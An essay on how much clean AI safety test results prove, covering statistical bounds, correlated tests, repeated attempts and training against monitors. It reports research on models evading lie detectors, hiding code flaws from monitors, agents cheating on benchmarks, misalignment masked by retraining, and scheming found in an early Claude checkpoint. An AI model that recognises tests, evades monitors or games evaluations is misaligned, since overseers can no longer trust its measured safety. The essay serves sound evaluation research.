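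Until 1963 most philosophers accepted that knowledge is justified true belief: someone knows a thing if it is true, they believe it, and they have good reason to. Edmund Gettier then published two counterexamples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells one of them with slight changes. Smith is waiting for a job interview when she sees another candidate, Nelson, count ten coins into her pocket, and overhears the boss say that Nelson will get the job. Smith concludes that the person who gets the job will have ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith gets the job, and she happens to have ten coins in her own pocket. Her conclusion is justified and true, but she is right by accident.

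Rushby (2020), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*, describes such stories as bad luck followed by good luck. Something goes wrong with the justification, but the belief turns out true anyway. He applies this to safety cases, where the belief is that a system is safe and the justification is the argument and its evidence.

Suppose the coding agent really is safe and takes an unauthorised action in only 1 of every 50,000 sessions. The company runs its 3,000 test sessions on a network that imitates the outside world, so that the agent can reach simulated versions of other people's systems. A configuration error keeps that network down throughout the test, and any attempt to contact an outside system would have failed before the logging software could record it. The logs contain no unauthorised actions, so the company concludes that the agent is within its limit.

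The company's belief is true and seems well justified, because clean logs from thousands of realistic sessions are normally a sound reason for confidence. But with the network down, every agent would have produced clean logs. The belief is true only by good luck, because the bad luck of the network failure had left the test unable to detect an unsafe agent. The probability of a pass was 1 whether or not the agent was safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the Kemeny-Oppenheim measure is 0, and the company should be exactly as confident as it was before testing.

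Customers are getting a safe agent, but the company now trusts a test that a reckless agent would also pass. If the next version is reckless, nobody will be able to tell from the logs, so a regulator who accepted the first pass will have no ground for rejecting the second.

The company may not know that its network was down, but it can still allow for the possibility. Suppose the test is the strict one, and a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a fault made the result clean regardless of what the agent did. Safe agents then pass 91% of the time and unsafe ones 19%, so the ratio falls from 9 to about 4.8. A better test could not raise the ratio above 10, because even if unsafe agents never passed while the network was working, they would still pass in the 10% of cases where it was not. In general, if the chance of such a fault is d, the ratio cannot exceed 1/d, however many sessions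 the company runs.

Rushby makes a related distinction between two kinds of doubt about evidence. Testing samples only some of what a system might do, and he calls this weakness graduated because developers can reduce it by testing more. He calls a faulty means of judging the results a noetic defeater. It undermines the whole basis of the evidence, and tests with such a fault "have no evidential value". The dead network is a defeater of this kind, so another 30,000 sessions on it would add no more evidence than the first 3,000 did.

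### The indefeasibility criterion

Some philosophers responded to Gettier by adding a condition to justified true belief, that the justification has no defeater. Smith fails this condition because she would have abandoned her reasoning if she had learned that Nelson was not getting the job.

The condition needs refining, because true information can mislead. In a standard example, a teacher sees a student called Tom Grabit steal a library book. The teacher doesn't know that Tom's mother has said he was far away that day and his identical twin was in the library. Learning this would shake anyone's confidence. But the mother is delusional and there is no twin, so the teacher seems to have known all along that Tom stole the book. The condition therefore has to be that every defeater is itself defeated. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers who take this approach still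 disagree about what counts as a defeater.

Rushby leaves that dispute to the philosophers. He reasons that only someone omniscient could be certain of having the truth, so a safety case should aim for a belief that is as well justified as people can make it. His indefeasibility criterion requires the developer to be so sure of having dealt with every doubt and objection that nobody can imagine new information that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby require that no credible doubt remain that could change the decision to deploy. The coding company would fail both versions. Whether the network was up is an obvious question, and if it was down, the company would have no evidence. The company could easily check by having a script deliberately contact an outside system during each session and confirming that the contact appears in the logs.

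Rushby answers the objection that nobody can list every doubt by asking for evidence about the search. A developer cannot prove that it has found every hazard, but it can show how it searched, how diligently, and how well the same method has worked in the past. Reviewers then weigh that evidence like any other. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a case can be indefeasible even with residual doubts, as long as the developer accepted them knowingly and recorded them. The criterion excludes doubts that the developer never noticed, or noticed and ignored.

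This makes the criterion usable but doesn't fully resolve the difficulty. The search for doubts is itself a kind of test, and finding none counts as a pass. The worth of that pass depends on how likely the search would have been to find nothing even if there were something to find. Engineers in older industries can check their methods against decades of accidents, but AI developers have a much shorter record. The standard also creates an awkward incentive, because a team that can imagine fewer doubts will meet it sooner. The criterion therefore works best when the people looking for doubts don't work for the developer and would be pleased to find one.

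Rushby also considers the opposite worry, that reviewers will use the criterion to justify endless far-fetched objections. He expects a good case to make this harder, since the developer will already have recorded and answered most of the objections a reviewer could raise. That is plausible for objections to an argument's wording, but less so for the objection that a model may be sandbagging, because a convincing answer may need experiments that nobody has yet run.

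### Four sources of lucky passes

An unsafe coding agent could come through its evaluation in four main ways, each of which raises the denominator of the likelihood ratio:

- **Chance.** The agent misbehaves rarely, and none of the sessions that would have gone wrong happened to come up.
- **Repeated attempts.** The company tests many versions, or reruns the evaluation after each failure, and reports the clean run.
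- **Faulty tests.** The network is down, the logs miss some connections, or the tasks never give the agent a reason to touch an outside system.
- **Recognised tests.** The agent detects that it is in a test and behaves differently from how it would with a customer.

Running more sessions makes an unsafe agent less likely to pass by chance. It helps little if the network is dead or the agent recognises the test, because an unsafe agent will then pass the extra sessions too. But if the company reports only its best run, extra attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

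## How much a run of clean tests proves

Chance is the easiest of the four sources of lucky passes to calculate. If the coding agent takes an unauthorised action in a fraction p of its sessions, and the sessions are independent, it gets through n sessions cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. An agent exactly at the company's limit of 1 in 10,000 would produce 3,000 clean sessions 74% of the time. An agent at twice that rate would do so 55% of the time, and an agent at ten times that rate about 5% of the time.

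An agent at the limit is about 15 times as likely to produce the clean record as one ten times worse, but only 1.35 times as likely as one twice as bad. So the company has good evidence that its agent is not ten times worse than the limit, but hardly any that it meets the limit.

### The upper bound

A reviewer can also ask which failure rates the record rules out. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate satisfies

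(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failure is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 3,000 sessions it is 0.000998, or about 1 in 1,000. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is close to 0.05, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is tolerably accurate even for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50, where the rule gives 15% and 6%.

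The company's sessions thus support a limit of about 1 in 1,000, ten times looser than the one it claims. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean sessions that the real claim needs:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For 1 in 10,000 this is 29,956 sessions. At 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 and the number rises to about 46,050.

Public safety benchmarks are much smaller than that, so a clean result on one can be respectable evidence against common failures but is nearly useless for ruling out rare ones. Kaur calculates that a model that answers 1 prompt in 1,000 harmfully would give no harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100 with 95% confidence takes only 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and seven of the eight test suites she examined are at least that large.

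Good systems can also fail a test that requires a perfect record. An agent that misbehaves in 1 of every 20,000 sessions has half the failure rate the company claims, yet it would complete 29,956 sessions without a failure only 22% of the time. The company could instead plan a longer test that allows one failure, which would need about 47,400 sessions to give the same 95% bound. An agent with a tenth of the claimed failure rate would pass the longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the zero-failure test.

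### What 95% confidence means

The 95% bound is a confidence bound, so it does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the agent's rate is below 1 in 1,000. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains how confidence intervals differ from credible intervals. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and what the analyst believed beforehand. People often read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals.

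Suppose that every agent the company builds misbehaves in either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000 sessions. If half of its agents have the lower rate, an agent with 3,000 clean sessions has a 94% chance of being one of them. If only one in ten has the lower rate, the chance is 62%. The test record and the 95% bound are the same in both cases.

Confidence intervals and Bayesian credible intervals sometimes agree. A reviewer who starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely will, after 3,000 clean sessions, be almost exactly 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. But this reviewer should expect only an even chance that the next 3,000 sessions will also be clean. A safety case that turns a statistical bound into a degree of belief therefore has to state the starting assumption. Developers who can defend only a few such assumptions can use conservative Bayesian methods.

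### Error bars that shrink to nothing

Many evaluation reports use a simpler formula, which rests on the normal approximation, the assumption that an average over many tests follows a bell curve. If a fraction f of n tests fail, the standard error is

√(f(1 − f)/n)

and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of f. With no failures, f is zero and so is the standard error. The company would report a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0%, as if it had proved that the agent never misbehaves. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same warning for agents that succeed on every run or fail on every run.

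When Bowyer and colleagues applied the formula to a 20-question test of tool use, some intervals collapsed and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They also simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3 to 100 questions each, in which they knew the true score. At 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The researchers recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better near 0% and 100%. They consider the exact Clopper-Pearson method, which gives the zero-failure bound above, a little too cautious, though for a safety claim it is better to err towards caution.

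Their advice allows the normal approximation for tests with thousands of questions, but the company has 3,000 sessions and the formula still gives zero. For rare harms, whether the approximation works depends on how many failures the evaluators can expect to see. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, they can expect 0.3 failures in 3,000 sessions.

Evaluators should also say whether an interval is one-sided. The bound of 1 in 1,000 is one-sided, with the whole 5% error above it. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the upper limit to about 1 in 810 for the same run of clean tests.

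### Repeats of the same scenario

All of these calculations assume that the sessions are independent. Suppose the company wrote only 300 scenarios and ran each of them ten times. If a scenario gives the agent no reason to touch an outside system, ten clean runs of it provide little more evidence than one.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect. For groups of m results whose correlation within a group is ρ, it is

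1 + (m − 1)ρ

and dividing the number of results by it gives an effective sample size. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 3,000 sessions are worth roughly 545 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would be worth 300.

Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula, because the design effect describes how much an average varies and 545 is not a real count of trials. Using 545 anyway would give a bound of about 1 in 180. She prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each scenario has its own failure rate. For the same record and correlation, that model gives a bound of about 1 in 290, which is still much weaker than what the company thought it had shown.

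In real evaluations, the loss of precision can be large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) tested Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for shared passages made the standard error about three times larger, which leaves the test about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Miller also shows that repeating a question averages out the randomness in the model's answers but not the luck in which questions the evaluators chose, so extra runs eventually stop helping.

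*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems drawn from different numbers of templates. The score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.24 points when they were ten variants each of ten templates. In the second case, 95% intervals that ignored the grouping contained the true score only about half the time. The correlation among problems from the same template was 0.74. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, the correlation among tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. Because the correlation can differ this much between test sets, the company can't simply assume a convenient value for it.

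The coding company also can't calculate the correlation from its own clean record, because 3,000 identical results show no variation within scenarios or between them. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero in this case. Qiu's experiments suggest that the company could estimate the correlation from other systems' results. In those experiments, the results of ten earlier coding systems predicted the spread of a typical new system's scores to within 3%, as long as the tasks came from at least two repositories. The company could likewise use earlier versions of its agent that did misbehave. It would have to defend the assumption that their correlation applies to the current agent, since Qiu studied success at ordinary tasks rather than rare harmful actions.

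### One run or every run

An average score also hides how consistently an agent behaves. Researchers therefore report up to three figures, in which "pass" means completing the task rather than supporting a safety claim:

- pass@1 is the average success rate of a single run.
- pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k runs.
- pass^k is the chance of succeeding in all k runs.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran 507 business tasks 20 times each. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 46% on single runs and solved 85% of the tasks at least once, but only 12% every time. GPT-6 Astra's average was only somewhat higher, at 58%, but it solved 47% of the tasks on all 20 runs. If each of Astra's runs had been an independent draw with a 58% chance of success, it would have solved only about 0.002% of the tasks every time. Its successes were concentrated in tasks that it could nearly always do,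 which is the same correlation that weakens repeated safety tests. Coding agents are often inconsistent too. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores were two to three times lower when an agent had to succeed in all three runs rather than in any one of them.

The right figure for a safety case depends on the argument. The coding company needs something like pass^k, because a customer who runs 1,000 sessions wants all of them to be clean. An agent at the claimed limit would complete all 1,000 cleanly 90% of the time, and one that fails in 1 of every 1,000 sessions would do so only 37% of the time. For an inability argument, pass@k is the right figure because an attacker may need to succeed only once, and pass^k would make a dangerous model look harmless.

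A pass@k of zero may not be reassuring. If a model fails a dangerous task in all ten attempts, its estimated pass@k is 0% for every k up to ten. But the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 26% per attempt, and at that rate an attacker with 20 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

The danger also depends on how much progress the attacker loses after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses tests that divide a dangerous task into milestones and start the agent from each one. In its example, the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, the paper's simplest bound allows 169 attempts before the chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the bound allows only 10. The result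 assumes that the agent succeeds at least as often from the prepared starting points as it would in real use, which the test does not check.

### What testing alone cannot show

Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software fails rarely enough for use in aircraft. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take about 114 years.

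The two NASA engineers also examined ways around this. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which programmers find and fix bugs. For one experimental program, the model implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Separate teams can also write several versions of the program and combine the outputs by vote. The reliability calculation for this approach assumes that the versions fail independently, which nobody could confirm by experiment at such low failure rates.

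Software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. Littlewood writes elsewhere, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest".

Butler and Finelli conceded that testing can demonstrate even very low failure rates if a system handles few inputs and engineers can test each one much faster than it arises in real use. A system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 16 days of testing. They set this case aside because such systems are rarely real-time ones. Their flight software took in about ten inputs a second, so a single mission contained hundreds of thousands of chances to fail.

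A coding agent is closer to the exception than to the flight computer. Its limit applies to each session, and the company can run thousands of copies at once. For illustration, the table assumes that a session takes 20 minutes and costs one dollar, and that the company runs 1,000 copies in parallel.

| Risk limit | Clean sessions needed at 95% | Testing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 hour | $3,000 |
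| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 10 hours | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 6 weeks | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 3 billion | 114 years | $3 billion |

The company therefore can't use the 1993 limit as a reason not to test its claim of 1 in 10,000 properly. The limit still applies to claims near one in a billion, and in practice to much weaker ones. Computers can run 3 million sessions, but someone has to come up with enough different realistic scenarios to make the sessions worth counting. Butler and Finelli also noted that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. If the company's monitoring software raises a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, staff will have to investigate 3,000 false alarms over 3 million sessions without dismissing a real one. A new version of the agent also needs new tests, unless the company can show that the old results still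 apply.

Tests that involve skilled people reach the limit much sooner. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts to break a model, adapting each to the last, has carried out one trial rather than a hundred. No company can repeat such a campaign 30,000 times. A skilled campaign can still provide far stronger evidence than a single automated prompt, but evaluators have to estimate its likelihood ratio before they can claim that it does.

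Bloomfield and Rushby are more skeptical, saying that red-teaming and random testing of foundation models give only "very low confidence". They are right when a system must fail as rarely as an aircraft, or when a model's eventual use is unknown. Their view seems too harsh for a narrower claim like the coding company's, provided that the scenarios resemble customers' work and the monitoring catches every failure.

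Aviation handles the gap partly by extending trust in stages. Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, observes that flight tests before certification might provide only a thousand flights, a tiny fraction of what an aircraft type will fly over its life. He suggests that regulators need enough confidence for the first six months with a small fleet, and can then use that experience to justify the next six months with a larger one. The coding company could likewise release its agent to a few customers first and count their sessions. Extrapolating from such a record to much rarer failures requires further assumptions.

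### Planning and reporting the test

Before testing begins, the company should fix its sample size, what counts as a failure, and how many failures it will accept. Otherwise it could keep testing until it happened to get a clean stretch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that their guarantee needs a separate calculation if evaluators choose the number of tests or the acceptance rule after seeing results. The plan can allow early stopping if the statistics account for it. *Physical AI* describes a method that compared robot controllers with up to 32% fewer trials without raising the error rates.

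The company should report an upper bound along with the exact numbers of tests and failures. A bare "0%" could mean no failures in 10 tests, or 4 in 1,000 after rounding. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers and found that they count different things. One figure came from repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can be used directly in the zero-failure formula.

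The unit also matters when there are failures. According to Kaur, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 test prompts. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of them were harmful. A reader can therefore work out a failure rate per prompt but not per response, even though users receive individual responses. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and tests. None of the documents gave the information about correlation needed to interpret such a result.

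The coding company could report that it planned and ran 3,000 sessions, ten for each of 300 scenarios, and recorded no unauthorised actions. It would give the upper bound as 1 in 1,000 if the sessions are independent and about 1 in 290 if the correlation is 0.5. It should also list every session that crashed or that staff discarded, because an unauthorised action might have caused the crash. If the company had dropped 30 such sessions and each had contained an unauthorised action, the agent's failure rate in testing would have been about 1 in 100.

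## Passing after repeated attempts and selection

The coding company's 3,000 clean sessions are much weaker evidence if they came from its tenth attempt at the test. An agent that takes an unauthorised action in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, ten times the company's limit, has about a 5% chance of passing one such test without a violation. If the company can repeat the test up to ten times and report only a clean run, that chance rises to 40%. An agent exactly at the limit would almost certainly produce a clean run within ten attempts, so the likelihood ratio between the two agents falls from about 15 for a single test to 2.5.

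A reviewer would have learned far more from the unreported runs. If nine of the ten runs each contained at least one unauthorised action, the full record contains at least 9 such actions in 30,000 sessions, or three times the limit.

Repeated attempts don't always weaken a pass this much. If a company scraps each agent that fails and builds a different one, its eventual pass may be as strong evidence as a pass on the first try.

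### Three routes to one pass

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises an example from Matt MacDermott that illustrates the difference. (CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering.) In the example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. Only 10% of the ideas work. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

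Suppose the developer trains a model from a random idea, tests it once, discards it if it fails, and starts again with another idea. Out of every 100 models, 9 aligned ones and 9 misaligned ones pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned, as with the strict test discussed earlier. The number of discarded models doesn't change this chance, because each model is tested only once and one model's failure doesn't help the next one pass.

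Now suppose the developer keeps a single model, tests it up to five times, and accepts any pass. If chance affects each result independently, an aligned model will almost certainly pass at least once. A misaligned model will do so with probability

1 − 0.9^5 = 0.41

The chance that a passing model is aligned is then

(0.1 × 0.99999) / (0.1 × 0.99999 + 0.9 × 0.41) = 0.21

or about 21%. This is the right figure for a reviewer who knows the rule but not how many attempts the developer needed. Knowing the number changes the answer dramatically. A pass at the first attempt still means 50%. A pass at the second means 10%, because the earlier failure exactly cancels it. A pass at the fifth attempt, after four failures, leaves about 1 chance in 6,600 that the model is aligned.

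The third route is to train the model to pass by penalising it whenever it fails. MacDermott assumes that, for any misaligned model that fails, a very small change to its internal settings would produce a misaligned model that passes. Training makes many small changes like this, and would probably find that one before it found one that made the model aligned. Misaligned models would then pass about as often as aligned ones, so the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall back to 10%.

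| What the developer does | Chance that a passing model is aligned |
|---|---|
| Discards each failing model and trains another from a new idea | 50% |
| Tests one model up to five times and accepts any pass | About 21% |
| Trains the model to pass the test | Perhaps 10% |

The first two figures follow from the assumptions. MacDermott offers the third as an intuition, because nobody can be sure how the penalty will change the path of training. In his analogy, two people each want to give a fortune to a French speaker. One asks strangers in the street to translate a phrase and pays the first who can. The other puts up a poster announcing the phrase and the prize, so the first person to walk past looks up the translation.

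### How far the example applies

The 50% figure depends on each new model being an independent draw, but real candidates are rarely that different from one another. The same people usually think of all the ideas, and a model retrained with a few changed settings is barely a new candidate. Critics of the example also pointed out that alignment may be easy enough that many ideas will work, or so hard that almost none will.

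The number of discarded models matters when the candidates are correlated. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half the ideas work and an 80% chance that none do. Each idea still has a 10% chance of working on average, and if the first model passes, the chance that it is aligned is still 50%. But each failure makes it more likely that none of the ideas work. If five models have failed and the sixth passes, the chance that the sixth is aligned is about 6%.

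The base rate and the test could both be much worse. MacDermott accepts that if only 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%. Several such tests could make up for this, but only if their errors were independent.

Discarding models is also expensive. In the example, the developer trains an average of 5.6 models to get one that passes. Few companies would throw away four or five finished frontier models, and they are more likely to repair a model that fails. Even a developer that never trains on its test will use the scores to decide what to try next. This falls between drawing models at random and training them to pass. MacDermott expects it to spoil a test much less than direct training does, and machine learning researchers routinely choose among models this way.

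The strongest reply to MacDermott is that training on a test can make more models aligned. If it raised the aligned share from 10% to 60% and every model then passed, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% if the developer had discarded the models that failed instead. But the developer couldn't use that test to tell whether the share was 60% or still 10%, because every model would pass in either case. So a developer might be right to train on a test, but it can't then offer the pass as evidence.

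### What happens when developers train against a test

Experiments suggest that the result of training against a test depends on the details. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained small language models using a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity. An undetected lie earned 2 points, a true answer 1 point, and a detected lie −1, so the best strategy was to lie without being caught. This scoring imitates human raters who prefer a pleasing falsehood when they don't notice that it's false.

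Some models learned to evade the lie detector and gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time, while others became much more honest. The outcome depended on how accurate the detector was, how strongly training held the model close to its original behaviour, and how much the model could explore new answers. With a training method that learns from a fixed set of answers instead of the model's own attempts, deception stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. That is a large improvement, but a model that lies in close to a quarter of its answers is still not honest. Cundy and Gleave could tell honesty from evasion because they knew the true answers and used a separate AI judge to check for lies. A developer with only the lie detector would have had trouble doing so.

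Varied tests seem harder to evade. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to hide security flaws in code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor saw only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to argue that the flaw was harmless. When Anthropic trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to hide more flaws without being caught. The paper presents this as tentative support for training against strong and diverse tests.

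A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each kind, the agents proposed training methods, saw how the resulting models scored on three to five benchmarks, and kept trying for up to 48 hours. They never saw the test questions, and the researchers also kept back one benchmark that the agents did not know about.

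The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten kinds of misbehaviour, but the improvement did not carry over when the agents optimised for only one benchmark. So repeated attempts against several different tests can produce a real improvement. Someone who knew only MacDermott's third figure would not expect this. The result is limited, though, because beating an untrained model is a much lower standard than any risk limit in a safety case.

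The agents also tried some of the shortcuts that human developers might. The researchers monitored 1,601 research runs and excluded the 2.4% in which they found cheating. One common trick was to resubmit an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, like the retesting in MacDermott's example. Other agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or concealed a step that broke the rules.

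Selecting the best of many attempts inflates the winning score, even when the attempts are honest. Chen and colleagues warn that their best result is biased upwards because it is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores followed a bell curve, the highest score would on average be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

### Passing after a repair

When a model fails a safety test, its developer will usually train it further and retest it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied whether such repairs work on emergent misalignment, a known problem in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave much more widely. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

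The researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. On the standard questions for detecting misalignment, the retrained model gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was 0.41%. The original GPT-4o had a rate of zero.

This difference is small, but they found a much larger one when they mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mix, GPT-4o's misalignment rate stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the coding instruction. Adding harmless data had made the misalignment hard to detect with the standard questions but had not removed it, so a developer that reran only those questions would have reported a successful repair.

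### Choosing the version that passes

A developer can also select for a pass without training on the test. It saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and can test each one and release the one that does best. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tried this on twelve open models as a defence against emergent misalignment. In experiments with medical training data, it found a checkpoint from before the misalignment appeared for eleven of the models, but no safe checkpoint for the twelfth, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1.

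Stopping early is a sensible way to get a better model, but the result the developer used to choose a checkpoint is poor evidence of that checkpoint's safety. Suppose the coding company saved 20 checkpoints, all ten times worse than its limit, and ran 3,000 sessions on each. The chance that at least one had a clean record would be 64%. The company needs to test the chosen checkpoint again, on sessions it didn't use to make the choice.

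*Alignment Forecasting* (2026), which tries to predict misalignment from a model's training data, shows how misleading a selection score can be. It compared several prediction methods on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the data reserved for design choices, the most flexible methods scored up to 0.95 and a simple one scored 0.92. On the final test, which used stronger models, the simple method scored 0.79 and the flexible ones 0.74 to 0.77. Anyone relying on the earlier scores would have picked a worse method and greatly overestimated its performance. The researchers had foreseen this because the earlier data contained only weaker models, so they chose the simple method on other grounds before running the final test.

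### The dispute over Claude 4

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) included the company's first detailed alignment assessment, which covered many ways the models might be misaligned. The writer nostalgebraist doubted that the process behind the assessment would have kept Anthropic from releasing a misaligned model.

As nostalgebraist described it, Anthropic ran the same tests on many checkpoints, used the results to guide further training, and in effect continued until a model passed enough of them. Any model released this way is therefore guaranteed to have passed. It might be aligned, but it might have learned to behave well only in cases like those tested, or be deceiving its testers. The released checkpoint could be a "lucky roll" that passed these particular tests but shares the other checkpoints' tendency to fail similar ones.

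Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early checkpoint of an Anthropic model and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to deploy that version even internally. Apollo did not test the version that Anthropic released. Anthropic thought a new evaluation would have given more reassuring results, but nostalgebraist replied that a developer who keeps producing checkpoints until one looks aligned will of course believe this.

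Two co-authors of the assessment responded. One said that it was not a safety case, and that Anthropic could not have written one based mainly on Opus 4's alignment because the model was not aligned enough. The argument for release was mainly that the model was not capable of causing a catastrophe. This co-author also said that most of the testing was an active search for inputs that would make the model misbehave, rather than a fixed set of questions, and that Anthropic had not tried very hard to train away the misbehavior it found. But they conceded that an active search can have the same problem, because a developer can also keep adjusting a model until its best testers find nothing.

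The other co-author disputed the stopping rule, saying that Anthropic continued until it was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify a delay, and that it gave less weight to tests that had influenced training. Anthropic did not strictly separate these tests from the others, and had not deliberately held back any test until the end. The co-author also argued that a deceptive model would very probably have slipped up at some point during development, and that Anthropic had examined earlier checkpoints and models.

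The replies weaken the charge that Anthropic presented a lucky pass as proof of safety, since it did not offer the assessment as proof. They do less to answer the underlying objection. It is right to discount the tests that influenced training, but readers could not check the discount without knowing which tests those were and how often Anthropic used them. The point about slip-ups is good and suggests a way forward, because a full history of checkpoints is harder to fake than one final result, though outsiders would need to see that history to give it any weight.

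### Keeping a test informative

The most direct remedy is a held-out evaluation, a test that plays no part in training the model or choosing which version to release. Nostalgebraist wanted some such tests to be run only on the final checkpoint, as a condition of release. In MacDermott's example, even after a developer has trained on one test until it is worthless as evidence, a single pass on a held-out test of the same quality raises the estimated probability of alignment from 10% to 50%.

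Keeping a held-out test's questions secret isn't enough if the test has the same weaknesses as the tests used in training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends checking how correlated the failures of the held-out and training tests are. It quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models. He expects that a developer could train against one fixed detector that reads a model's internal activity, then build a new one that works. But if the developer kept updating the detector during training, the model might end up with internal activity that no detector of that type could read. Another researcher, Bronson Schoen, replies that a held-out detector is useful only if there is reason to believe that training has not compromised it, and he worries that companies will assume it is uncompromised until somebody proves otherwise.

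A held-out test also stops being held out once the developer studies why the model failed it and repairs the model accordingly, because the test has then guided development. The coding company should therefore write several batches of scenarios before it starts, keep them sealed, and open a new one after each repair. It can reuse the old scenarios to check that a repair worked, but it should count only the new batch as evidence for release. Having different people write each batch would make it less likely that all the batches miss the same problem.

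In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the agents improved their methods using one set of benchmarks, and the researchers used a held-out benchmark to pick a method for further testing. The final test was a simulated conversation audit that had influenced neither step. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on almost every comparison in that audit. Each agent also had to describe its method in writing before seeing any results, and nobody could change the description afterwards, so the agent couldn't invent a better rationale once it knew the score.

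Even with fresh tests, enough attempts will produce a lucky pass, so the company should decide beforehand how many it will allow. Suppose it allows five and wants at most a 5% chance that any version over the limit gets through. It can allot 1% to each attempt, which then needs about 46,050 clean sessions, compared with 29,956 for a company that tests only once. The plan should also say what happens after a fifth failure, such as abandoning the release, because a sixth attempt could raise the total chance above 5%.

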